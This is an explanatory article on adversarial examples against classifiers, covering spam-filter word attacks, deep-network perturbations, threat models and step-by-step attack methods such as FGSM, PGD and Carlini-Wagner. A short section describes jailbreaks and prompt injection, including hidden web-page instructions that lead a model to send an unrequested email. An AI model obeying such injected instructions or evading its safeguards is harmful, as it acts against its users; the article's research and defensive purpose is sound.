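# Adversarial input perturbations: a known limit of statistical classifiers

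## How a statistical classifier learns and how it is tested

A classifier is a program, fitted to labelled examples, that assigns each input to one of several classes. Spam filters, malware detectors and programs that name the object in a photograph are all classifiers. Many classifiers label nearly every ordinary input correctly, yet fail on an input that someone has changed slightly to cause an error. Specialists call such a change an adversarial perturbation, and the changed input an adversarial example. Researchers demonstrated this weakness in spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 they found it in deep neural networks, the many-layered models now standard in image recognition. The weakness is easiest to understand by looking at how engineers build and test a classifier.

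### Inputs, scores and the decision boundary

A classifier works on lists of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has three brightness values (red, green and blue). A spam filter may use one number for each word in its vocabulary, 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 if it does not. Each list can serve as the coordinates of a point. Every possible image of this size is then a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and nearly identical images are points close together.

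The classifier uses the list to compute a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes an image network that was trained on 1.3 million photographs and produces 1,000 scores, one for each kind of object. The network's last step, the softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which engineers read as probabilities. With only two classes, a single score and a threshold are enough. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer switches from one class to another.

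In the simplest case the score is a weighted sum. Suppose a spam filter gives "free" a weight of 1.5 and "prize" a weight of 1.2, and blocks any message that scores above 0. A message with both words scores 2.7, so the filter blocks it. Words typical of office mail have negative weights, such as −0.9 for "agenda", −0.7 for "attached" and −1.2 for "minutes". If the sender adds those three words at the bottom, the score drops to −0.1 and the message goes through with the advertisement unchanged. The weights come from counting how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. In a naive Bayes filter, for years the usual kind, a word's weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio of those two frequencies, so a word 4.5 times as common in spam gets a weight of about 1.5.

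A classifier of this kind is linear, so its decision boundary is flat, which means a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. A neural network passes the numbers through several layers of sums with a non-linear step after each, so its boundary can bend in complicated ways.

### Loss, gradient and training

The weights and other adjustable numbers in a classifier are its parameters. The network that Krizhevsky and his colleagues built has 60 million of them, far too many to set by hand, so engineers let a procedure choose them. The procedure needs a measure of how wrong the classifier is on a given example, called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. This loss is about 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 and rises to 4.6 when it is 0.01.

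Training searches for parameters that make the loss small on the training examples. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2018), a survey of attacks on machine learning, describes the usual objective as the loss on the training data plus a regularisation term, which typically penalises large weights.

The search relies on the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter alone changes. If raising a weight by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.002, the entry for that weight is 2, and the weight should go down. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step against their gradients, computes the gradient afresh, and repeats:

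new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient of the loss

The same calculus applies if the parameters stay fixed and the input varies. The gradient with respect to the input has one entry per pixel or word, which gives the rate at which the score or the loss changes as the value for that pixel or word changes. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the list of weights. This list is the same for every input, so adding "agenda" helps any spam message get past the filter.

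### What test accuracy measures

A classifier with enough parameters can fit its training examples perfectly and still do badly on new ones. Engineers therefore keep some labelled examples out of training and use them as a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of these test examples that the classifier labels correctly when their inputs are unaltered.

The test relies on the assumption that training and test examples are "independent and identically distributed", meaning that one data-generating process produces all of them and no example depends on another (Goodfellow, 2018). Under that assumption, if a classifier makes 150 errors on 10,000 test inputs, its long-run error rate on inputs from the same source is 1.5 per cent, give or take about a quarter of a percentage point.

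Test accuracy is an average in which each kind of input counts in proportion to how often it appears. Suppose every ordinary image lies close to a region of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, but a randomly drawn input has only a one-in-a-billion chance of landing in any such region. A test with 10,000 random inputs will then miss all of these regions 99.999 per cent of the time. Someone who wants to cause an error can search for these regions deliberately, and needs to find only one input inside them.

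An attacker breaks both parts of the assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data and are independent of one another. The attacker picks inputs that the ordinary source would hardly ever produce, and can resend an input that has already worked. Goodfellow (2019) notes that most research up to 2019 had dealt with the change in distribution.

Repeated inputs alone can greatly increase a classifier's error rate. *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2013) describes a malware detector that was right on 99.96 per cent of files in laboratory tests. In a ten-week test on newly collected files, with weekly retraining, it caught 87 per cent of the malicious ones. In one of those weeks, 1,842 files arrived that differed in their bytes but had exactly the same internal structure, probably because one automatic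 generator had produced them. The detector represented them all as a single point, which lay just on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and it missed 37 per cent of that week's malicious files.

The relevant measure against an attacker is worst-case error, the share of inputs for which at least one permitted change produces a wrong answer. It cannot be inferred from average error. Biggio and Roli describe two hypothetical classifiers, where the one that is more accurate on clean inputs loses accuracy faster as the attack grows stronger. Clean accuracy is measured by testing, which Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, describe as trying a system in several conditions and observing what happens. They distinguish testing from verification, which aims at an argument that covers conditions nobody has tried.

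### Measuring the size of a change

"At least one permitted change" has no meaning without a limit on the size of the change. A norm usually measures this size. For example, if a three-pixel image has brightness values (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the altered image has values (0.53, 0.16, 0.80), the change is (0.03, −0.04, 0).

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, here 0.04.
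- The L2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squares: √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.

When every number in an image changes by the same amount, the difference between the two norms grows with the number of pixels. If every number in the 224 by 224 colour image changes by 0.04, the L-infinity norm is 0.04, but the L2 norm is about 15.5. Some researchers therefore divide the L2 norm by the square root of the number of coordinates, which gives a typical change per coordinate. Others use the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes (0.07 in the example). It suits text and files, where it can equal the number of words or keywords that an attacker has added.

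### Spam filters, 2004 to 2006

Biggio and Roli trace the first work on this problem to research on spam in 2004. Spammers were already padding their messages with innocent words, but it was unclear whether this helped them get past filters. Adding random words mostly did not help. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Graham-Cumming recalls his 2004 experiment, in which only 0.04 per cent of the spam messages with random words added got past his filter.

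Better-chosen words got spam past one filter but not another. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu (2004) generated 1,000 versions of one short advertisement for each number of added words. With 100 common English words added, SpamBayes passed 943 of the 1,000 as legitimate, while CRM114 caught them all. Critics objected that the test messages had almost no header information, which real filters use heavily.

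Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, tested a naive Bayes spam filter against an attacker that had full knowledge of the filter and could add up to 20 words to each message. The filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. A version that accounted for the attacker's best strategy missed 93, but it also required complete knowledge of the attacker.

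The name "good word attack" comes from Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, who trained two linear filters on half a million messages labelled by Hotmail users. They counted how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through:

| What the attacker can do | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from public word lists | 112 words | 149 words |
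| Send a few thousand test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| Send more than 60,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

The maximum entropy filter was the better of the two by ordinary standards, letting through 31 per cent less spam at the same rate of false alarms. But it was also much easier to defeat for anyone who could query it, because it put large negative weights on some words. The only effective remedy that Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining, which restored both filters to roughly their original performance against the word lists already in use.

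### The hope in non-linear classifiers

In a linear filter, a good word has the same effect on the score of every message. In a non-linear classifier, the effect of a change depends on the rest of the input. Around 2010, the idea spread that this dependence would make non-linear classifiers hard to evade.

Šrndić and Laskov's PDF detector seemed to support this. They took the file that the detector most confidently classed as harmless and copied all of its features into 5,000 malicious files. This cut the accuracy of a linear version of the detector to about 50 per cent. A non-linear version, a support vector machine that scores a file by its similarity to selected training examples, missed 30 files, up from 28. Šrndić and Laskov admitted that they had no rigorous explanation, and suggested that the non-linear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert.

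When a classifier's score is a smooth function of the input, an attacker can use its gradient to find the direction in which the score falls fastest. Biggio, Corona, Šrndić, Laskov and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, followed that direction step by step, within a limit on the total change. On a different set of PDF files, where the attacker could only add keywords, 5 to 10 additions almost always defeated a linear classifier. The attack also defeated non-linear support vector machines, but needed more additions.

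Neural networks at first looked much more robust because the search stalled far from the decision boundary, where their score is nearly flat and the gradient is therefore close to zero. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards known harmless files, it succeeded far more often. An attacker who had no access to the real classifier and instead trained a substitute on 100 files did only slightly worse.

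Biggio and Roli later judged the earlier hope mistaken. Copying a harmless file was an attack suited to linear classifiers, so surviving it did not show that a classifier would withstand an attack designed for non-linear ones.

### Deep networks, 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues wanted to understand what deep networks learn. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), they looked for the smallest change, in the L2 norm, that would move an image into a different class. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected visible alterations to the object or its background. The changes were almost invisible. In one set of photographs, the network classified every altered image as an ostrich.

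They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Their most detailed figures are for MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The sizes in the table are typical changes per pixel, on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Classifier | Error on the test set | Average change at which every training image fails | Error on training images under random noise of size 0.3 |
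|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, light penalty on weights | 7.4% | 0.062 | 15.6% |
| Linear, very heavy penalty | 20% | 0.14 | 22.7% |
| Neural network, two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 5% |
| Neural network, two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 4.3% |
| Network built on an autoencoder | 1.9% | 0.086 | 3.1% |

The larger two-layer network makes hardly any mistakes on the test set, and random noise more than four times the size of the adversarial change barely lowers its accuracy. The adversarial change, however, makes it misclassify every image. The classifier that required the largest change to cause errors had by far the highest test error.

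Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network that generalises so well could fail on images indistinguishable from ordinary ones. They tentatively suggested that adversarial examples might be so improbable that a test set never contains one, yet still lie next to virtually every test image. Rational numbers have a similar property. A number picked at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being rational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. The researchers said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

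*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which many people had taken for a flaw specific to deep networks. The paper concludes more broadly that a classifier can do excellently on a test set without having learned the concepts that make the labels correct.

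## What counts as an adversarial perturbation

Take an input x with true label y, a classifier f, and a limit ε (epsilon), called the perturbation budget. In the standard definition, a change d is an adversarial perturbation of x if

f(x) = y, ‖d‖ ≤ ε and f(x + d) ≠ y

where ‖d‖ is the size of d in a chosen norm. The classifier is right about x, the change stays within the budget, and the classifier is wrong about x + d, the adversarial example. In an untargeted attack any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack the attacker wants a particular one, such as "dog" for a photograph of a cat.

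Robust accuracy is 100 per cent minus the worst-case error. Nobody can try every change, so researchers report the highest error their attack produced. A weak attack therefore makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

For colour photographs, a common budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, or 8 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference, to compare changes of this size with routine image processing. The adversarial changes averaged 0.067, compared with 0.006 for saving the image again as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. A person who looked closely could see the adversarial change in a minority of images.

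### Three definitions of an error

The standard definition compares the classifier's answer on the changed input x′ = x + d with c(x), the true label of x, but the change may also have altered the right answer. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three definitions that researchers use.

| Definition | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | The classifier's answer changes, whether or not it was right before |
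| Corrupted instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | The answer differs from the true label of the original input |
| Error region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The answer differs from the true label of the changed input |

The three definitions agree whenever the classifier is right about x and no change within the budget alters the true label. Both conditions hold for a correctly classified photograph when the budget allows only invisible changes.

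The definitions can also disagree. Suppose a message is spam exactly when it contains both "free" and "prize", and a filter applies this rule. If someone deletes "prize" from a spam message, the filter correctly lets the message through, because it is no longer spam. Under the error-region definition, this filter has no adversarial examples, since it never makes a mistake. The deletion is still a successful attack under the other two definitions.

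The prediction-change definition can also make a bad filter look safe. Suppose a message is spam if it contains both "free" and "prize", but a filter has learned to block it only if it also contains 98 other words. If each of the 100 words appears in a given message with probability one half, someone has to add all the missing words, about 50 on average, to change the filter's answer. But adding whichever of "free" and "prize" is missing, one word on average, is enough to make the filter wrong, because the message is now spam and the filter still passes it.

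Diochnos and colleagues proved a general result for rules of this kind, which require every feature on a list to be present. Flipping the answer takes, on average, about half as many changes as there are features in the learned rule. Producing an error takes, on average, at most one more change than the number of features in the learned rule or the true rule, whichever is shorter. They recommend the error-region definition for this reason.

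It is hard to apply, however. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that changed inputs usually have no labels of their own, and adopts the corrupted-instance definition. Most experiments also use this definition, reusing the original label and relying on a perturbation budget small enough to preserve it.

### A digit that people read differently

That reliance can fail on handwritten digits. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned a 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels. They also altered digits without changing any pixel by more than 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, and showed the results to 40 people. They counted an alteration as successful if at least 70 per cent of the people agreed on a new label. An automatic method succeeded on 37 per cent of digits, and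 altering digits by hand succeeded on 88 per cent.

One classifier was mathematically proven to keep the original label for 87 per cent of test digits under any change of up to 0.4, but it agreed with people on only 12 per cent of the hand-altered digits. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed labels that people no longer accepted. The standard definition counts this stability as robustness, while the error-region definition counts most of these answers as mistakes. If people cannot agree on a digit for an image, it has no true label, and Tramèr and colleagues exclude it from their definition. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) discusses a related failure, in which a deliberately large change leaves the classifier's answer the same.

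A smaller maximum perturbation size would exclude the altered digits, but it would also exclude larger changes that people ignore. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in one photograph with a pineapple. Adding random noise with the same L2 norm as that change left the bird clearly recognisable.

The problem is not limited to any particular norm. If a distance measure placed every input closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify everything correctly, because the nearest example would always have the right label. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem.

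### Similar failures with other causes

Random noise and natural corruption, such as blur, snow or fog, do not depend on the classifier. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) measures average accuracy over 15 types of corruption at five strengths each. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst change for a particular classifier. The two can differ greatly. For example, the digit networks classified images with random noise well but misclassified every adversarially altered image.

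A data shift is a change in the source of the inputs, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) places such shifts under non-adversarial robustness, because nobody has picked the inputs to cause errors.

In data poisoning, an attacker changes the classifier itself by tampering with its training examples. An adversarial perturbation changes only the input to the classifier, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls evasion. A backdoor attack combines the two, with the attacker planting a pattern in the training data and later adding it to an input. Protection against one attack may not help against another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that adversarial training, which trains a classifier on newly generated adversarial inputs, can leave a backdoor undetected.

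Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that mean nothing to people but that networks assigned to familiar classes with 99.99 per cent confidence, including white noise labelled as a lion. The standard definition does not cover these images, because they have no original input and none of the available classes is right. *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples* (2024) uses the term "grounded" for adversarial examples that start from an ordinary input, as distinct from those an attacker makes from scratch.

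### Stickers, rewording and odd angles

Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example" while working with Szegedy, prefers a definition that does not limit the size of the perturbation. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The attacker need not start from an ordinary input. Failed attempts also count, because otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100 per cent. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act similarly refers to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" and sets no limit on size.

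NIST describes an experiment in which researchers caused a classifier to misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. The stickers are plainly visible and change some pixels by a large amount, so they exceed any small L-infinity limit, though they might satisfy a limit on the number of changed pixels. Drivers can still read the signs, so the classifier's misreading is an error, and the stickers are adversarial in Goodfellow's sense whichever norm is used.

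The number of changed words matters even less for a reworded spam message. The message is still spam if it contains the advertisement, even if the sender has replaced all the other words. If the rewording removes the advertisement, the filter is right to let the message through.

A photograph of a bus from an odd angle may differ at almost every pixel from one taken from the front. If a classifier mislabels the photograph, the mistake is an ordinary error when a passer-by happened to take it, but the same photograph is an adversarial example when an attacker tried one angle after another until the classifier failed. Hendrycks and Dietterich include slight tilts among their tests of natural changes. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) conclude more generally that an adversarial example is special because an adversary supplied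 it, and need not have any special properties of its own.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing requests that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, such as a web page, and the model may send an email its user never asked for. Both fit Goodfellow's definition because the attacker chooses the input to cause an error, but neither has a natural measure of a "small" change.

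Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, attribute the difference to the role of the original input. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, "dog" becomes the correct label, so the attack has not caused an error. The budget rules out such cases. But a language model that should never explain how to build a bomb should not do so in reply to any text. There is no original label to preserve, so there is no reason to keep the attacker close to a starting text.

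The error is also harder to define, because "harmful" has no formal definition and researchers often use another language model to decide whether an answer qualifies. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful passage and it does, the output is harmful but doesn't reveal a new weakness. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that developers train models towards different goals, and that some tests even count respect for copyright as a security property. Success is often clearer in prompt injection, where researchers can check, for example, whether the model sent the email the attacker wanted.

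NIST lists both attacks separately, under generative AI, but the line between them and evasion is not sharp. Its discussion of evasion includes an attack that draws a forbidden word out of text characters, which led a chatbot to answer a request it refused in plain English. Jailbreaks are closest to the classical problem when they have to get past a safety classifier, which screens requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. A harmful request that gets through is a classification error, much like spam that gets past a filter. The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 concerned classifiers of this type.

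### Threat models

A threat model states what the attacker knows, wants and can change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals, while in a black-box attack they only observe outputs or work with a substitute model. NIST calls the cases in between grey-box, for example when the attacker knows a network's architecture but not its parameters.

Gilmer and colleagues also consider whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker must choose a method first, the defender can collect the inputs it produces and train on them. If the defender moves first, the attacker can tailor each input to the finished classifier. Spam is a repeated game in which both sides keep adapting.

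Their main contribution is a list of five limits on what the attacker may submit:

| Limit | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with a change that no person can detect | No convincing real case found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, cropped to escape detection |
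| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets past both guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

### Why the small-norm rule became standard

By July 2018, well over fifty papers had used much the same rules. The attacker receives a random input from the data and may add any change up to size ε in some norm. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant this as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. Researchers can assume that an input very close to a labelled example has the same label, so a computer can score altered inputs without people having to label each one. They can't assume this for inputs farther away. Results are also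 easy to compare because every research group has the same task.

The researchers who framed the problem around small perturbations hoped that a solution would also work against other kinds of attack, but by 2018 this had not happened. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best available defence for handwritten digits, which was built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit clear, the defended classifier got every image wrong. When they drew a line across the image at a random angle, it usually took about six tries to cause an error.

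Few real attackers have any reason to keep their changes within a norm bound. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. A malware author can rewrite the whole program as long as it still works. An attacker who can choose the input can also submit unmodified ones until the classifier gets one wrong. Norms also do not capture what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change in every norm of this family.

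The rule has nevertheless lasted, and *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) still calls the L-infinity version the "field-standard threat model". Rando and colleagues defend it as a necessary but not sufficient condition for robustness, since an attacker with more freedom can always make the small changes too. They think research on language models has suffered from the lack of an equally precise problem. Researchers could define one, for instance by limiting jailbreaks to added text of a fixed length, but most have preferred to study attackers without limits.

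## How a small change defeats a classifier

### Ten thousand small changes

In a simple example, each input has 10,000 coordinates and belongs to one of two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each coordinate is the sum of a weak signal, which is +0.02 in class +1 and −0.02 in class −1, and independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single coordinate matches the class only 50.8 per cent of the time. The most accurate classifier adds up all the coordinates and answers +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

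For an input of class +1, the sum has a mean of 10,000 × 0.02 = 200. The variances of independent coordinates add, so the sum has a variance of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100. The classifier errs only when the sum falls below 0, which is two standard deviations below the mean. That happens 2.3 per cent of the time, so clean accuracy is 97.7 per cent. The calculation for class −1 is the same with the signs reversed.

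Now an attacker moves every coordinate by 0.04 against the true class. For class +1, the sum drops by 10,000 × 0.04 = 400, so its mean falls from 200 to −200, and its standard deviation stays at 100. The classifier is now right only when the sum is more than two standard deviations above its new mean, so accuracy falls to 2.3 per cent.

If a coin toss decides the sign of each change instead, the 10,000 changes mostly cancel. Their total has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.04 × √10,000 = 4. This raises the standard deviation of the sum from 100 to √(100² + 4²), or about 100.08, and accuracy stays at about 97.7 per cent.

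| Change to each coordinate | Accuracy, all changes against the true class | Accuracy, random signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.01 | 84.1% | 97.7% |
| 0.02 | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 0.03 | 15.9% | 97.7% |
| 0.04 | 2.3% | 97.7% |

In each row, the two kinds of change are the same size. In the last row, both measure 0.04 in the L-infinity norm and 4 in the L2 norm. Many tiny changes that push the classifier's output in the same direction add up to a large effect, while random ones cancel.

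The example is a numerical case of a construction by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They point out that a shift of twice the signal makes the weak coordinates look exactly as if they came from the other class, so no classifier that uses only these coordinates can recover the right class. Their full version adds a coordinate that matches the class 95 per cent of the time and that such a small change cannot reverse. A classifier that used only this coordinate would be slightly less accurate on clean inputs but would remain 95 per cent accurate under attack.

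The change an attacker needs shrinks as the number of coordinates grows. With n coordinates, a signal of 2/√n in each gives the classifier 97.7 per cent accuracy on clean inputs, and a change of 4/√n in each defeats it. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 coordinates, so the change needed is about 0.01, a hundredth of the noise in each coordinate.

### The linear argument

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, applies this reasoning to any linear classifier, with the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If each input value may change by at most ε, the attacker raises the score most by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative. Every term then pushes the score the same way:

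largest change in score = ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If the weights have an average size of m, this equals εmn. The budget ε applies to each coordinate separately, so the effect on the score grows in proportion to n while the L-infinity size of the change stays the same. With random signs, the typical effect is only ε√(w₁² + … + wₙ²). When all the weights are equally large, the chosen signs are √n times as effective as random ones, or about 388 times for the colour image.

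*Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (2019) gives a formula for the accuracy of a linear classifier under attack when its inputs are normally distributed. Accuracy depends on the average margin in favour of the right class, minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights, all divided by the standard deviation of the score. In the example this is (200 − 0.04 × 10,000) / 100 = −2, which again gives an accuracy of 2.3 per cent.

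The spam filter described earlier failed because a few words had large negative weights. An image classifier can fail even if no single weight is large. Digital photographs usually record brightness in 256 steps and discard anything finer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that a classifier therefore has no good reason to respond to differences smaller than one step. A linear classifier responds to them anyway if they line up with its weights.

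Goodfellow and his co-authors tested the argument on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of ordinary digits. After they moved every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction given by the weights, it misclassified 99 per cent. The added pattern did not look to people like anything that separates a 3 from a 7. A change of 0.25 is visible, but nearly all pixels in these images are either ink or blank paper, and people still read the digits easily.

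### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no single list of weights to read off, but the gradient of its loss with respect to the input plays the same role. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which the 2014 paper introduced, treats the loss as if it were linear near the image and takes the best step for a linear function:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss at x)

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the true label, and works backwards through the layers to get the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The attacker then adds ε to each value whose gradient is positive and subtracts ε from each value whose gradient is negative, clipping any result outside the valid brightness range to the nearest end of that range. The size of each gradient entry does not matter, because under an L-infinity limit of ε the attacker gains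 most by changing every pixel value by the full ε.

The best-known example comes from the same paper. GoogLeNet, an image network from 2014, classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence. Goodfellow and his co-authors changed each pixel value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The network then classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

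The method also worked on whole test sets. At ε = 0.25, a neural network misclassified 89.4 per cent of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network misclassified 87.15 per cent of images at ε = 0.1.

Training on random noise did not help. When Goodfellow and his co-authors trained a digit network on images with ε added to or subtracted from each pixel at random, it still misclassified 86.2 per cent of FGSM images. Such noise has almost no effect on a weighted sum, so the network rarely saw an input harder to classify than the original.

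Researchers disagree about how close to linear neural networks are. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found more bends in a network's response along the FGSM direction than along random ones, contrary to the linearity assumption behind FGSM. But Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that the score of the wrong class rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, because a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight overall. Whichever explanation of adversarial examples is correct, FGSM needs only a gradient that points in roughly the right direction.

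### Projected gradient descent

One large step can miss, because the gradient changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh before each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test of robustness. In their notation, with Π for the projection, each step is

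xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(gradient of the loss at xₜ))

1. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss there and moves each pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. The projection Π brings back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the valid brightness range.
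4. The attacker repeats the second and third steps a fixed number of times.
5. The attacker may start again from other random points, and the attack succeeds if any run produces a wrong answer.

For example, suppose the budget is 8 brightness steps, α is 2, and a pixel has an original value of 100. The pixel can then take any value from 92 to 108. If it is at 108 and the gradient step raises it to 110, the projection returns it to 108. A pixel with an original value of 250 can't go above 255, the maximum brightness.

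Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, uses typical settings on a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. A run has 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, enough to cross the permitted range more than twice. Each image gets three random restarts. The loss levelled off before the twentieth step.

FGSM is PGD with a single step of size ε from the original image. When the budget is small, the two often find similar adversarial examples, according to Mądry and colleagues. FGSM alone cut the accuracy of one of their undefended digit networks from 99.2 per cent to 6.4 per cent at ε = 0.3. The extra steps matter more when the loss function curves sharply, as it can in a network trained to resist attacks. Such a network may look robust against FGSM and still fail against PGD.

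PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change, because the loss can have many separate peaks. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended in different places, but for any one image the final losses were close together, with no extreme values. The team conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist, so accuracy under PGD remains an upper limit on robust accuracy.

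### The attack of Carlini and Wagner

PGD fixes a budget and looks for the largest loss within it. Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round and looked for the smallest change that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer, the target. An optimiser can't easily handle the condition "the network must answer with the target class", because the answer jumps from one class to another. They therefore replaced it with a quantity that varies smoothly enough for gradient descent:

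g(x′) = the highest score of any other class − the score of the target class, or 0 if this is negative

This gap is positive while another class is ahead and reaches 0 when the target class catches up. The attack then minimises the squared L2 size of the change plus the gap multiplied by a constant c:

‖d‖² + c × g(x + d)

The first term keeps the change small and the second pushes the network's answer towards the target. If c is too small, the attack barely changes the image and fails. If c is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest c that worked by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, and ran up to 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each value they tried.

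Two further choices made the search more reliable. First, the attack uses the scores before the softmax converts them into probabilities. When a network is very confident, small changes to the image barely affect the probabilities, so their gradient is tiny near the original image and then grows abruptly, and no single value of c suits both stages. Second, the attack writes each pixel as ½(tanh(v) + 1), where v can be any number. This expression always lies between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can vary v freely without producing an invalid image. Afterwards, Carlini and Wagner rounded each pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels and confirmed that the attack still worked.

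"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" uses a different version of its attack for the L-infinity norm, which measures only the largest change to any pixel. Gradient descent on that norm reduces the change to one pixel, lets the change to another grow, and goes back and forth without progress. The modified attack instead penalises every change above a threshold and lowers the threshold by 10 per cent whenever all changes are below it.

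The table shows attack results for 1,000 photographs that Inception v3, an image network with 1,000 classes, had classified correctly. Each cell gives the average L-infinity change for successful attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Any wrong class | Random target class | Hardest target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient sign step | 0.004 (100%) | 0.064 (2%) | none (0%) |
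| Repeated gradient sign steps | 0.004 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.03 (98%) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.004 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) | 0.01 (100%) |

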